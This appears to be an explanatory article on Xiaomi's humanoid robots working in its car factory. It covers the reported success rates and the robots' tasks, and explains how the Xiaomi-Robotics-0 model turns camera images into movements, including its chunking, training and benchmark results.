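# Xiaomi's humanoid robots in its car factory and the 98% success rate

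## What did Xiaomi report in July 2026?

On 14 July 2026 the Chinese electronics and car maker Xiaomi reported that humanoid robots in its car factory were succeeding in 98% of their attempts to load self-tapping nuts, up from 90.2% in March. A self-tapping nut cuts its own thread as a tool tightens it. At the nut-loading station, the robots place these nuts on fixtures on both sides, ready for tightening. Xiaomi said the robots' success rate differed by one percentage point from the human pass rate, which is the share of workers' operations at the same station that meet the quality standard. The robots had also started sorting the side covers of center consoles and folding empty parts boxes, and reached 90% in each job.

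Lei Jun, Xiaomi's founder, chairman and chief executive, wrote in a post that the robots had completed four months of "internship" in the factory, according to the Chinese news portal 凤凰网 in *雷军谈小米机器人汽车工厂“实习”* (2026). He said the hardest thing for a robot there is to handle large, irregular, flexible parts steadily over a long time. The post came with an uncut video of the cover sorting, which runs for 15 minutes according to 辛 (2026) in *小米机器人亮出4个月“实习成绩单”*. Xiaomi's official account continued the internship joke, saying the robots were one point short of *zhuanzheng*, the step by which a Chinese trainee becomes permanent staff.

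Xiaomi repeated the same numbers to investors a month after posting them on social media, in its *Results Announcement for the Three and Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026), filed with the Hong Kong stock exchange. PricewaterhouseCoopers reviewed the interim results under a standard for financial information, so the success rates are unaudited and remain Xiaomi's own measurements.

The 98% success rate applies only to nut loading, as Parolari (2026) noted at the time in *Xiaomi ha convertido su fábrica de coches eléctricos en una escuela*, adding that people still have to step in. The robots did the two newer jobs about as well in July as they had done nut loading in March. Xiaomi also kept a way for staff to take over a robot remotely if a failure looked dangerous or irreversible, according to 中华网's *小米机器人工厂实习新进展 成功率显著提升* (2026).

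The robots had not permanently taken over the station. In an interview a week later, 网易's *对话小米具身游洋威* (2026), You Yangwei, who leads work on robot manipulation at Xiaomi, said the team was running pilots at many stations. Nut loading was the most stable, but even there the team set aside time every week to test the robots in the real factory. You Yangwei put the robots about one point below skilled workers and about one point below what the factory would require of a finished product.

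TechNode, an English-language site that covers Chinese technology, reported that the cover sorting was the first time any humanoid robot had worked continuously for a long period on flexible workpieces (parts that bend or change shape when handled) in a car factory. The longer Chinese account on 中华网 described it as a first for Xiaomi's robots, which is a much smaller claim. In July, the public evidence that the robots had worked for a long period was 15 minutes of video.

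### The company, the factory and the 76 seconds

Outside China, most people know Xiaomi for its phones. It shipped 31.2 million of them in the second quarter of 2026, making it the world's third-largest phone seller. Phones, household devices and related services still bring in more than three quarters of its revenue. Xiaomi launched its first car, the SU7 electric sedan, in 2024 (Robotics and Automation News, 2026). It delivered 104,199 cars between April and June 2026, 28% more than a year earlier. The robots work at its car factory in Yizhuang, Beijing.

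A humanoid robot has a head, a torso, two arms and usually two legs, and its makers intend it for places built for people. These include the parts of a car factory where conventional automation has not replaced workers. The factory divides the work of building a car into many small jobs. Each job has a fixed location, called a station, where a worker or a machine does the same thing to every car or part that arrives.

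The stations share a cycle time, which is how long each has to finish its job before the next part arrives. A station that overruns makes the stations after it wait. On Xiaomi's line the cycle time is 76 seconds at the fastest pace, or about 47 cycles an hour. Futurism thought the robots looked slow at this rate and that two people could surely do the job quicker. That is probably true, but a worker who finishes early still has to wait for the next part, so the robots have to finish within the cycle time every time, and working faster than that matters less.

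The nut-loading station is in the die-casting workshop, where machines force molten metal into molds to make large pieces of the car's body. The pieces at this station are floor sections, according to Clubic's *Ce robot de Xiaomi travaille presque aussi bien qu'un humain en usine* (2026). Both new jobs are in the logistics area of the final assembly workshop. So in four months the robots went from one station to three, and from one workshop to two.

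It is less clear for the 98% figure than for the March figure whether the robots kept to the 76-second pace. *Xiaomi reports 98% success rate for factory humanoid task*, from the trade site humanoid.guide, criticizes Xiaomi for giving no cycle time, uptime or count of parts handled. The article relied on TechNode's summary of a Chinese report, so these details may have been lost along the way. Even so, without a pace or a number of attempts, the 98% rate is hard to compare with the March figure, which came with both a pace and a duration.

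### From 2021 to the March trial

Xiaomi formally started its humanoid project in 2021 and showed its first humanoid in August 2022, almost two months before Tesla exhibited a prototype of its Optimus robot. For the next two years, Xiaomi said almost nothing about humanoids in public. The fullest history of the project is 时代财经's *小米机器人火了，世界机器人大会现场排队互动* (2026), a report from a Beijing robot fair that draws on a conversation with Xiang Diyun, the head of Xiaomi's robotics division.

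Xiaomi kept working on its robots, and by 2024, Xiang said, one weighing about 50 kilograms could run at 12 to 13 kilometers an hour. Lei Jun was unimpressed and kept asking what the robot was for, as he had since the project began. The team couldn't answer that with running and somersaults, so it stopped showing them off and turned to the software that decides what a robot should do with its hands. Xiang's account flatters Lei, but it is consistent with what came next.

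Trials on the production line began in 2025, according to 钟's *雷军晒小米机器人工厂"实习"视频* (2026). The "four months" in the July announcement is the time between two published figures. Because the trials were already under way, the rise from 90.2% to 98% was not the result of the robots' first four months on the job.

The first of those figures came in early March 2026. Zhang and Xing (2026), in *Xiaomi Humanoid Robots Begin Internships in Car Factories*, reported that Lei wrote on the messaging platform WeChat on 2 March that the robots had begun working autonomously at the nut-loading station and moving material boxes. They ran on Xiaomi-Robotics-0, a vision-language-action model, which is a neural network that turns camera images and an instruction into robot movements. On 3 March, the Internet Info Agency (2026) reported that two robots had worked for three hours without a break, had succeeded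 on both sides of the nut-loading station 90.2% of the time, and had met the 76-second cycle time. Three hours at that pace is about 140 cycles, a small sample for a success rate given to one decimal place.

Lei wrote that a laboratory can fail ten thousand times before it succeeds once, while a factory needs ten thousand successes in a row. Neither the March figure nor the July one is close to that standard. Lei admitted that the robots might still look "clumsy" and predicted that large numbers of humanoids would be working in Xiaomi's factories within five years. *Xiaomi's humanoid robots start 'internship' at auto plant* (Ma, 2026) reported both remarks in English.

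Xiaomi's president, Lu Weibing, was even more cautious, telling CNBC at the Mobile World Congress, a trade show in Barcelona, that the robots "weren't doing an official job, more like the interns". Lu said the hardest part was keeping up with a line that produces a car every 76 seconds, and that the two robots had managed it. TechRepublic's *Chinese Robot 'Interns' Hit 90% Success Rate in Factory Floor Test* (2026), which is based on the interview, develops the comparison by pointing out that interns have supervisors and that someone corrects their mistakes before they do harm.

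Lu said the robots completed about 90% of their assigned work over the three hours, which included moving materials as well as fitting nuts. The written reports use 90.2% only for fitting nuts successfully on both sides at once. These may be two descriptions of one measurement, with Lu rounding and generalizing for a television audience. TechRepublic listed two details that would have settled the matter, but Xiaomi had not published how often operators intervened or whether a half-finished cycle counted toward the 90%.

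### Which robot is it?

Reports disagree about the robot's name. Clubic and Outlook Business' *Humanoid Robots Join Xiaomi EV Line as ‘Interns’* call it CyberOne, but according to humanoid.guide, Xiaomi named no model in July. Xiaomi's stock exchange filing supports humanoid.guide's account, since it refers only to "our robots".

"CyberOne" works as a name for the whole family of Xiaomi humanoids, but it misleads anyone who looks up the 2022 machine. Xiaomi unveiled that robot in Beijing on 11 August 2022 under the English name CyberOne (Bangladesh Post, *Xiaomi unveils humanoid robot CyberOne*, 2022). Its Chinese name is Tieda (铁大), which Xiaomi still uses for later versions. 时代财经 identifies the robots in the March trial as the previous generation of Tieda, and reports that a new generation first appeared in public at the World Robot Conference in Beijing in August 2026. Some later coverage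 extends the English name in the same way. Long Văn (2026), in *Xiaomi khoe robot hình người đã có thể làm việc*, calls the robots that Xiaomi showed in November CyberOne 02.

That first machine stood 1.77 meters tall, weighed 52 kilograms and had 21 joints. So few joints in the whole body would have left few for fingers, which a robot needs to pick up nuts. The March robots were therefore probably a successor or a heavily rebuilt version, though the phrase "previous generation" does not confirm this.

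The new robot is shorter and heavier, at 1.70 meters and 66 kilograms, and has 66 joints, about half of them in its hands. Xiaomi's engineers used data from more than 2,000 jobs in the company's factories to work out how far the robot should be able to reach and bend, and they modeled its body on the workers who do those jobs now. According to You Yangwei, a robot that dances or does gymnastics needs powerful motors and does better with a small body, while a factory robot needs the right height and reach for its station and can save money and electricity with weaker motors. You Yangwei doubted that one machine could be good at both for the time being.

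At the conference, the new robot handed out bouquets and shook hands, both rather slowly. A staff member told a reporter that it was an industrial robot and that its speed shouldn't be compared with that of the performers. It had a light-gray body and a silver, helmet-like head, according to eWeek's *Xiaomi’s New Humanoid Robot Installs Nuts, Sorts Panels in EV Factory Trial* (2026). Xiaomi does not sell the robot. Its robotics business has no outside revenue, and its work so far consists of prototypes and internal tests.

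It is still uncertain which generation of the robot achieved the 98%. eWeek says the new robot worked in the factory for the whole four months, including the March run. 时代财经, whose reporter had access to the head of the division, says the older robot was at the station in March. The Chinese account is more likely to be right, but it doesn't establish which robot was used in July. It gives the older robot's 90% and the rise to 98% in a single sentence, without saying whether the machine had changed in between. If it had, some of the improvement may have come from better hands and joints rather than the software.

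An eight-hour run at the cover-sorting station followed in November 2026, according to Gasgoo's *Xiaomi Discloses Dual-Line Robotics Progress* (2026).

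## What jobs do the robots do, and why are they hard?

The robots work at three stations, loading nuts into a machine, putting trim panels in order for the assembly line, and folding up the boxes that parts came in. None of these jobs involves attaching anything to a car. Some reports said the robots did more. Assembly Magazine (2026) wrote in March that Xiaomi was using humanoids to assemble electric vehicles, though it then described robots taking nuts from a feeder and placing them on a fixture.

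### Loading the nuts

An automatic feeder delivers loose nuts to the robot, which picks one up, carries it to a positioning fixture and pushes it onto a pin. A sliding table and automatic tightening equipment then fasten the nuts to the car's die-cast floor, according to Xiaomi Tech's *How Xiaomi’s Tactile‑Enabled Robot Graduates from Lab to Automotive Assembly Line*. The two robots in the March trial probably each worked on one side of the station.

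Conventional machinery does everything before and after the robot's part. Engineers call the robot's job machine tending. It looks trivial because a person can pick up a nut and put it on a peg without thinking.

The nut is hard to fit partly because its hole has a spline, a ring of ridges parallel to its axis that must mesh with the pin. The nut therefore slides on only at certain angles, whereas one with a plain round hole would fit a round pin at any angle. If the spline had twelve ridges, for example, the nut would fit once every 30 degrees, and the robot might have to turn it by as much as 15 degrees to line it up.

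That angle is unpredictable because the nut sits differently in the robot's fingers each time. A purpose-built machine would avoid the problem with jaws cut to hold every nut the same way. The robot has a general-purpose hand, so it has to determine how it is holding the nut and correct for it. Its fingers may block the cameras' view of the nut, which is one reason Xiaomi combines vision with touch.

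ChinaEVHome's *Xiaomi Humanoid Robot Hits 90.2% Success Rate in Auto Factory Pilot* explains that the pin also attracts the nut magnetically. The magnetism presumably helps keep the nut on the fixture until tightening starts, but it also pulls on the nut while the robot is still lining it up. Magnetic force rises steeply as a gap closes, so the pull is strongest over the last few millimeters, where the robot has the least room to correct.

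Xiaomi published examples of failed attempts. In some, the ridges and the pin don't line up, and the nut jams before it is fully on. In others, the nut goes on but fits loosely, or the robot misses the placement altogether. ChinaEVHome reproduces Xiaomi's pictures of successful attempts, in which some nuts go straight on while others need a turn, a sideways shift or a second adjustment.

Those pictures partly show what Xiaomi counted as an error. All About Industries' *Humanoid Robotics Leap to 98 Percent Success Rate in Assembly* pointed out in July that the company had not explained this. In March, at least, Xiaomi evidently counted a nut as a success even if the robot needed a correction or two to seat it, which seems fair, provided the robot still finished in time.

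A missed nut is probably the least harmful failure, since a sensor or a worker can easily spot an empty pin. A crooked nut is worse because it may reach the tightening equipment. Humanoid.guide's *Xiaomi Deploys Humanoid Robot in EV Assembly Line* lists cross-threading (a thread that starts at an angle), incomplete tightening and damaged components as possible results. Because this nut cuts its own thread, a bad start could also ruin the floor casting, which costs far more than a nut.

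### Is 76 seconds slow?

The robots take 76 seconds to do one nut-fitting job, and the factory turns out a whole car in the same time. RoboHorizon's *Xiaomi Robot Hits 90% Success Rate* concluded from this that the robots were slower than the factory and would need to get "a whole lot faster".

This confuses how long a car takes to build with how often one comes out. If a line has 300 stations, each car spends more than six hours on it (300 times 76 seconds), but a finished car leaves every 76 seconds because the stations all work at the same time on different cars. A worker who fits one door seal has the same 76 seconds as a robot that loads nuts. Parolari makes a similar point, tracing the figure to the pace Xiaomi announced for the whole factory, where hundreds of industrial robots weld, paint, carry and inspect.

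If the robots finished in 40 seconds, they would stand idle for the other 36, and the factory would still make about 47 cars an hour. If they took 90 seconds, the line would slow to 40 cars an hour, unless the factory had a stock of finished floor parts.

RoboHorizon still has a point about speed. Finishing well within the 76-second limit wouldn't increase the number of cars the factory makes, but a faster robot could use the remaining seconds to free a jammed nut or tend a second machine. A worker who loads both sides in 20 seconds can do something else for the rest of the cycle, so two robots that need most of the cycle for the same nuts are worse value.

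### Sorting the console side covers

The console side cover is a long, soft, black plastic panel. Sorting the covers means putting them in the order the assembly line will need them. Consecutive cars often differ in color or equipment, and the person who fits the cover shouldn't have to search for the right one.

辛 and a November article by the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (2026), *人形机器人开始拼真活*, describe the routine most clearly. A driverless cart brings a bin of covers and stops in front of the robot. The robot gets the cover and slot numbers directly from the factory's production system, so it doesn't have to read a paper list. It lifts the cover out of the bin, turns around, lines it up with a narrow slot in a metal rack and slides it in. When a batch is complete, a cart drives it away and an empty cart takes its place, without anyone scanning a code or pressing a button.

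Here too, the robot does the handling and ordinary automation does the rest, with carts for transport and software to set the order. The timing is probably less strict than at the nut-loading station, because a rack of sorted covers gives the assembly line a reserve. A robot can take longer on one cover without delaying the line, as long as the robots keep up on average.

A soft panel is harder to handle than a rigid part. A rigid part keeps its shape, so a robot can calculate where one end is from exactly how it is holding the other. How much a soft panel sags and twists depends on where the robot grips it and how the robot moves. Parolari adds that a corner can catch on the bin as the panel comes out, and that the panel's center of gravity can shift.

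A longer panel makes this worse because the same error in the hand's angle moves the far end farther. On a half-meter panel, a two-degree error puts the far end almost two centimeters out of place, enough to miss a narrow slot. 辛 reports that the robot finely adjusts its grip on the cover before placing it. *小米机器人“实习”新挑战* (ITBear, 2026) describes the robot doing this by steadying the edge of the panel with one hand while the other changes its grip.

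The robot then has to fit the cover into the slot. If the tip of the soft panel catches on something, the panel can bend while the hand keeps moving forward. The hand meets less immediate resistance than it would with a rigid part, so the control software has to detect the problem from fainter signs. When a cover won't go in, the robot shifts its position slightly and tries again.

According to QbitAI, if a cover slips in midair or jams in the slot, a conventional arm stops with an error until someone resets it. That fairly describes an arm that repeats a fixed path, as many industrial arms do. But engineers can fit industrial arms with cameras and force sensors, so the softness of the covers alone doesn't show that the job needs a humanoid.

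QbitAI also mentions suction cups losing their hold on the plastic, but 辛 and ITBear both describe hands with fingers. QbitAI's writer may have made a mistake, or Xiaomi may have changed the robots' tools by November. Suction cups would make part of the job easier, because they can hold a smooth panel without wrapping around it.

Some of the difficulty is in keeping the robot balanced while it reaches. ITBear says the robot has to pick from three rows of bins, and the farthest covers are a long way from its feet. A robot standing still stays upright only while its center of mass is above the area its feet enclose. When the robot leans forward with an arm stretched out, its center of mass moves toward its toes, and the weight of the cover moves it slightly further.

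The robot puts a hand on the edge of the bin, much as a worker would. The hand carries some of the robot's weight, which lets it lean further without toppling. That leaves only one hand free to pull out a floppy panel, and the waist, shoulder and wrist have to move together as it pulls. An arm bolted to the floor would have no trouble with balance, but Xiaomi chose a robot shaped like a person.

### Folding the empty bins

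Car parts travel in returnable bins, which take up as much room empty as full unless someone folds them. 辛 describes a video Xiaomi released in July in which one robot sets an empty bin in front of another, and the second robot folds it. The robots can coordinate by sharing their progress through the factory's system. 辛 considers such coordination rare among the humanoids that companies have shown at work.

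A second video, which Lei Jun posted on 29 July, is weaker evidence of teamwork, although 钟 presents it as two robots working together. A white robot folds a box and pushes it aside. A black robot holds the camera and makes a victory sign.

Xiaomi was already testing a box-handling station in March, and the folding job may have grown out of it. Robotics and Automation News lists the station as a "toilet bin handling workstation", which is almost certainly a mistranslation of "tote bin".

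ITBear describes the folding in the most detail. The robot hooks a finger into a pull ring to release the latches on one side of the bin and folds that side. It then turns the bin so the latches on the second side face forward, folds that side, and stacks the bin with the others. ITBear also describes four robots pushing groups of bins at once under a central scheduler, while 辛's account has only two robots.

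Unlike the covers, the bin is stiff, but it has moving parts. Each hinged side swings along a fixed arc, which the robot's hand has to follow. If the hand leaves that arc, it strains the hinge or drags the bin across the table. The robot also has to pull the ring hard enough to open the latch without breaking it. To stack the folded bin, the robot has to grip, turn and align it using both arms together.

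Bins that go back and forth between a supplier and a factory also get damaged. ITBear reports a test in which a bent latch prevented a robot from folding a bin. The system raised an alarm and paused nearby equipment, and a staff member took control remotely and cleared the fault in eight seconds. Better aim would not have prevented the failure, because the bin itself was faulty.

ITBear names no source for its account beyond "the internet", so its exact numbers may be unreliable. It says the robots open the ring 92% of the time. A bin with two sides to release needs at least two pulls, and at that rate both would succeed only about 85% of the time, less than the 90% Xiaomi reports for the whole job. The 92% and 90% figures can both be right if the robot gets another try at a stuck ring, or if the 92% refers to whole bins, but ITBear doesn't say whether either is the case.

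According to the account, an experienced worker can reach over the bin and find the ring on the second side by feel, but the robot has to turn the bin until the latches face it, which adds a movement to every bin. ITBear reports that Xiaomi's engineers are improving the sensors in the robot's hands so that it can also find the latches by feel.

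## How does the robot turn camera images into movements?

The March trial used Xiaomi-Robotics-0, a vision-language-action model that turns camera images, an instruction and the current positions of the robot's joints into movements. Xiaomi released the model in February 2026, along with its code and a technical paper, *Xiaomi-Robotics-0* (2026).

For the paper, Xiaomi's engineers tested the model on a simpler machine than the factory humanoid. It had two arms with six joints each, grippers instead of hands, and three cameras. The factory system also uses touch sensors and reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). But a diagram from Xiaomi's March announcement, which ChinaEVHome reproduces, shows the same two kinds of network as the paper at the core of the factory system. The paper is a good guide to how the factory robots choose a movement, but not to how often they succeed.

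### From images to an action chunk

The latest camera images and the instruction go into a vision-language model, a neural network that handles pictures and text together. Xiaomi used Qwen3-VL-4B-Instruct, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. It accounts for most of the 4.7 billion parameters in Xiaomi-Robotics-0, which are the numbers that training adjusts.

The vision-language model splits the images into patches and the instruction into pieces of words, then turns each patch or piece into a list of numbers called a token. Each of the model's layers mixes information between tokens, so the token for the word "nut", for example, comes to include information from the patches where the nut appears.

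Xiaomi-Robotics-0 keeps what the layers have computed about each of these tokens in a store called the KV cache. A second network reads this store directly, so the model doesn't write out an answer as a chatbot would. This preserves details that a written description would probably lose, such as exactly how far the nut is tilted.

The second network, a diffusion transformer with 16 layers, generates the movements. It uses the positions of the robot's joints and the stored results from the last 16 layers of the vision-language model. It outputs an action chunk, a sequence of 30 movements that covers one second.

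Planning one second at a time keeps the motion consistent. A network that chose every movement separately might start turning the nut clockwise and then reverse direction a thirtieth of a second later. But planning ahead also makes the robot react more slowly, because it is carrying out a plan based on older images. Black, Galliker and Levine's *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (2025) describes this as a trade-off between consistency and reactivity.

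A humanoid also has to carry out the chunk without falling over. In the factory, a separate controller handles this, according to Xiaomi Tech. It ranks balance first, then safety, then the task, then everything else, and each goal can use only the freedom of movement left by higher ones. If reaching for a distant cover would tip the robot over, the controller shortens the reach. It solves this problem in under a millisecond, so it can repeat the calculation many times during a single movement of the chunk.

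### From noise to movement

Training the second network to output the correct movement directly would work badly when more than one movement is correct, although it would be simpler. For example, a nut that fits every 30 degrees may be 15 degrees out of line. Some people demonstrating the job will turn it 15 degrees to the left and others 15 degrees to the right. A network trained to minimize its average squared error will output the average of the two, which leaves the nut where it is.

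Flow matching avoids this by starting from random numbers, called noise, and shifting them in a few steps until they form a valid chunk. Some random starts lead to a left turn and others to a right turn, and both are acceptable.

For training, the engineers take a chunk *a* from a recording of a robot doing the job properly, and random noise ε of the same size. They mix the two in a proportion τ between 0 and 1:

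x = τa + (1 − τ)ε

At τ = 0 the mixture is pure noise, and at τ = 1 it would be the recorded chunk. In between, it moves in a straight line from one to the other with a constant velocity, u = a − ε. The network has to predict this velocity from the mixture x, the proportion τ, the images o, the instruction l and the joint positions s. Training reduces the loss

L(θ) = ‖v(o, l, s, x, τ; θ) − u‖²

where v is the network's prediction and θ stands for its parameters. In words, the loss is the squared distance between the velocity the network predicts and the one that leads to the recorded chunk.

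In one dimension, suppose the recorded movement is 4 millimeters to the right and the random number is −1. At τ = 0.4, the mixture is 0.4 × 4 + 0.6 × (−1) = 1, and the correct velocity is 4 − (−1) = 5. If the network predicts 4.5, the loss is 0.5² = 0.25, and training slightly adjusts the parameters to bring the next prediction closer to 5.

When the robot is working, there is no recorded movement to mix in, so the software starts from the noise alone. It uses the network to compute a velocity, moves the number at that velocity for a fifth of the way from τ = 0 to τ = 1, and repeats this four more times. With a velocity of 5, each step adds 1, so the number goes from −1 through 0, 1, 2 and 3 to 4.

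Later steps can correct an early mistake. If the network first predicts a velocity of 3 instead of 5, the number reaches only −0.4. Reaching 4 in the remaining four-fifths of the time then takes a velocity of 5.5, and a well-trained network will predict this from the new position. Four steps of 1.1 bring the number to 4, as before. For a real chunk, the network does this for all 30 movements together.

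During training, the engineers chose noisy mixtures more often than clean ones. A noisy mixture contains little trace of the right answer, so the network has to work it out from the images.

### Moving while the model computes

Producing a chunk takes 80 milliseconds on an Nvidia GeForce RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card. That is quick for a model of this size. *DiscreteRTC* (2026) reports 321 milliseconds for OpenVLA, an older model with 7 billion parameters, on a server-grade card. But the robot makes 30 movements a second, or one every 33 milliseconds, so 80 milliseconds is still long enough for more than two movements.

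The robot could stop and wait, which engineers call synchronous execution. If it made 10 movements between pauses, it would stand still for about a fifth of the time (80 out of every 413 milliseconds). Making all 30 movements before pausing would cut the idle time to 7%, but the robot would work for a full second without checking its cameras again.

In asynchronous execution, the robot continues with the old chunk while the model computes a new one. Both chunks may be good, but if one turns the nut left and the other turns it right, the hand jerks when the robot switches between them. Black, Galliker and Levine point out that this sudden acceleration is unlike anything in the training data. The robot can then end up in a position that no demonstration covered, where the model's next predictions are less reliable.

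The solution, real-time chunking, resembles the way software fills in a missing part of a photograph. The robot will make a few more movements from the old chunk before the new one is ready. The software fixes those movements at the start of the new chunk and guides the rest to follow consistently from them. This adds computation to every step of noise removal, when time is already short.

*Training-Time Action Conditioning for Efficient Real-Time Chunking* (Black, Ren, Equi and colleagues, 2025) moved that work into training. The network receives the frozen movements, called the action prefix, without noise and learns to continue from them. Xiaomi's engineers adopted this version.

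For example, if the old chunk's movements are numbered 0 to 29, the model might start on a new chunk after movement 9, using the latest images. This takes 80 milliseconds, which rounds up to three movements, so the robot makes movements 10, 11 and 12 in the meantime. The network gets movements 10 to 13 as its prefix and generates everything from 14 onward. When it finishes, the robot makes movement 13, which is the same in both chunks, and continues with the new movement 14 without a pause or a jump in its motion.

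The prefix has to be at least as long as the delay. Xiaomi's engineers trained the model with prefixes of up to six movements, enough for a delay of 200 milliseconds. Black and colleagues acknowledge that having to choose these delays in advance is a weakness of their method. A slower computer could cause longer delays than the model was trained to handle.

Asynchronous execution removes the pauses, but the robot still reacts slowly to unexpected events. In the example, if the nut slips just after the model takes in its images, the robot makes ten movements before the model takes in new ones and three more while it computes, so the robot responds more than four-tenths of a second after the slip. *RAVEL* (2026), published in September, aims to reduce this delay by adding a small, fast image network that feeds fresh images to the action-generating network between runs of the slower vision-language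 model.

*Start Right, Arrive Right* (2026) presents another way to join the chunks: choosing the starting noise so that the new chunk begins like the old one. This method needs no retraining, and it matched the success rate of real-time chunking in tests that included six real tasks.

### Why the model copies its earlier movements

Giving the network a prefix can lead it to make little use of the images. Movements a thirtieth of a second apart are nearly identical, so the network can get a low loss in training largely by continuing the movements in the prefix. Xiaomi Tech's *Xiaomi‑Robotics‑0* calls this the "lazy effect". It does little harm while a job goes well, but the robot also carries on when something goes wrong.

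Xiaomi's engineers saw this when they trained a version of the model with a prefix but without countermeasures and had it fold towels. To flatten a towel, the robot flings it out, which doesn't work if the gripper has caught several layers. When that happened, the robot often repeated the fling instead of letting go and taking a better grip.

Other researchers have run into the same problem. In *Scalable Behavior Cloning with Open Data, Training, and Evaluation* (2026), a robot missed an object and continued its movement into the bin anyway. Without the prefix, the same model moved less smoothly but responded to the miss. A shorter prefix also made the researchers' robot better at folding T-shirts.

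Xiaomi's main countermeasure changes the attention mask, which controls which tokens each token can draw information from. Previously, each movement in a chunk could draw on all the earlier ones, including the whole prefix. With the new mask, each movement can draw only on the few movements just before it, the images, the instruction and the joint positions.

If the limit is three, movement 14 in the earlier example can draw on movements 11, 12 and 13, which are all in the prefix, so it follows on smoothly. Movement 16 can draw on only one movement from the prefix, and movement 17 on none. From movement 17 on, the network has to use other information, mainly the images. Engineers call this a Λ-shaped mask, after the pattern of permitted connections.

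The mask probably weakens the shortcut but doesn't eliminate it. Movement 17 can still draw on movement 14, which drew on the prefix one layer earlier. Over 16 layers, some information about the prefix can reach the later movements this way.

The engineers also made it easier for the network to distinguish the prefix from the movements it has yet to generate. Each token has a number for its place in the sequence, and the engineers add 10 to the numbers of the new movements, which leaves a gap after the prefix.

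To counter copying, the paper also describes re-weighting the loss. During training, the engineers compare the model's current predictions with the recorded movements and give more weight to examples where the difference is large. Copying works for most examples because an arm usually just keeps going. It fails when the person in the recording changed course, perhaps to retry a grasp, so those examples gain weight. If they make up 5% of the data and each counts four times as much, their share of the total weight rises to about 17%.

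On its page for the model, Xiaomi (2026) describes a training technique that is not in the paper. The engineers hide random parts of the prefix but always leave the last few movements visible. The network can still join the chunks smoothly, but it has less of the earlier motion to copy.

### What Xiaomi trained it on

The robot data consists of about 200 million timesteps, each one moment in a recording of a robot at work. Some of it comes from public collections. Xiaomi's staff recorded the rest by remotely operating robots, which spent 338 hours taking Lego apart and 400 hours folding towels. At 30 timesteps a second, those 738 hours would make up about 40% of the total. Neither task involved loading nuts, so the factory robots must have needed further training.

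The engineers also used more than 80 million examples that pair images with text, such as captions, questions about pictures, and exercises in locating objects. These keep the vision-language model from losing its original abilities as it learns about movement. When the engineers left these examples out, the model scored zero on all ten tests of image understanding.

With these examples included, the model kept most of its abilities. It scored 40.8 on a test of reasoning about robot scenes, slightly above the original Qwen model's 40.0. But its score on questions about charts fell from 76.8 to 59.2, so Xiaomi overstates the result when it says the model "matches" the original. The loss hardly matters for this robot, which handles nuts and plastic covers and doesn't need to read charts.

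The engineers first trained the vision-language model to propose several possible chunks for each situation, with a score for each, and corrected only the proposal closest to the recording. This also handles a nut that can turn either way, since one proposal can go left and another right. They then froze the vision-language model and used its stored results to train the diffusion transformer from scratch. In the final stage, post-training, they adapted the model to a particular robot using only that robot's recordings. The prefix and the measures against copying belong to this stage.

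### How well it did in simulation

The engineers compared the model with others on three standard simulated tests, after training it on each test's data. LIBERO is a set of tasks for a simulated robot arm. CALVIN gives the robot 1,000 chains of five instructions and measures how many instructions in each chain it completes in a row. SimplerEnv takes models trained on recordings of real robots and tests them in simulated copies of the same scenes.

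| Test | Xiaomi-Robotics-0 | Best other model in the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO, average success rate | 98.7% | 98.2% |
| CALVIN, scene included in training | 4.80 of 5 | 4.67 of 5 |
| CALVIN, new scene | 4.75 of 5 | 4.53 of 5 |
| SimplerEnv, Google robot, scenes matched to reality | 85.5% | 76.5% |
| SimplerEnv, Google robot, varied scenes | 74.7% | 63.0% |
| SimplerEnv, WidowX robot | 79.2% | 72.7% |

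The LIBERO result is unrelated to the 98% success rate from the factory, though the numbers are similar. Several models score above 96% on LIBERO, so it no longer distinguishes them well. SimplerEnv is more informative, and Xiaomi's lead there is larger, but the model still failed at simple tasks. For example, it succeeded in putting a carrot on a plate only 62.5% of the time.

These results also leave out the timing problem. The paper's case for asynchronous execution rests on its two tests with real robots.

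### Lego and towels

In the Lego test, the robot had to take structures apart and sort the bricks into bins by color. The engineers used structures of 5, 10 and 20 bricks, with three designs of each size and three attempts per design. They also ran three attempts with 34 bricks, some loose and some joined in twos and threes, for a total of 417 bricks per method. They measured the share of bricks the robot sorted correctly and the number it sorted per minute.

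The four methods compared were π0.5, a model from the American company Physical Intelligence, and three versions of Xiaomi's own model. One version paused to compute, another ran asynchronously with a prefix but without the measures against copying, and the third was the complete system.

All four sorted a similar share of the bricks correctly. The two that paused, π0.5 and Xiaomi's synchronous version, did slightly better than the two that didn't. The engineers say this is because an asynchronous robot reacts more slowly and grips less precisely, which puts the bricks under tension and can send them flying out of the work area. The complete system was the fastest.

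In the towel test, the robot had to take a towel from a tray, flatten it, fold it in half twice and put it aside. Each method ran for two 30-minute sessions with six different towels, and any attempt longer than two minutes counted as a failure. The complete system folded 1.2 towels a minute, compared with about 1 for the other three.

The comparison with π0.5 is somewhat unfair to π0.5. The engineers fine-tuned both models on the two tasks with the same settings, but the general training of Xiaomi's model had already included those tasks. The comparison between versions of Xiaomi's model is fairer, since they all started from the same point. It suggests that the measures against copying help, but the engineers tested them only together, so the results don't show how much the mask or the re-weighting contributed.

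These measures improved speed, but the March robots already met the nut-loading station's 76-second cycle time and still failed on almost one attempt in ten. In the Lego test, running without pauses slightly reduced accuracy. So asynchronous execution may help explain how the robots keep up with the line, but it probably doesn't explain the rise from 90.2% to 98%.

A later demonstration, in April 2026, was closer to fitting a nut. Xiaomi showed the model putting earbuds into their charging cases, which requires placing each earbud to within a millimeter. After training on 20 hours of data for the task, the robot packed three pairs in a row without failing. This is encouraging but limited evidence of reliability, because a robot that succeeded with only 60% of earbuds would still place six in a row about one time in twenty.

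### Which version produced the 98%?

Xiaomi has not stated which version of its model was running when the robots reached 98%. It named Xiaomi-Robotics-0 in March, when it reported the 90.2% figure. Neither 辛 nor TechNode's *Xiaomi updates progress on humanoid robots in auto factory* (2026) names a model when reporting the July result.

The release dates of Xiaomi's new AI models don't show whether the factory robots use them. All About Industries reported that Xiaomi introduced two new models at the same time as the 98% figure, and Xiaomi (2026) dates its page for a successor, Xiaomi-Robotics-1, to 16 July, two days after the announcement. But a company can start using a model in its factory long before or long after releasing it.

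When Xiaomi announced the eight-hour run in November, it described both models and linked Xiaomi-Robotics-1 to a trial in a furnished apartment, but still did not say which model ran in the factory, according to IT之家's *小米机器人“双线突破”* (2026). A version of Xiaomi-Robotics-0 with months of extra factory training seems the most likely source of the 98% success rate, since Xiaomi had built the system around that model and credits the improvement to four months of iteration.

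## How do touch and practice improve the robot's grip and fit?

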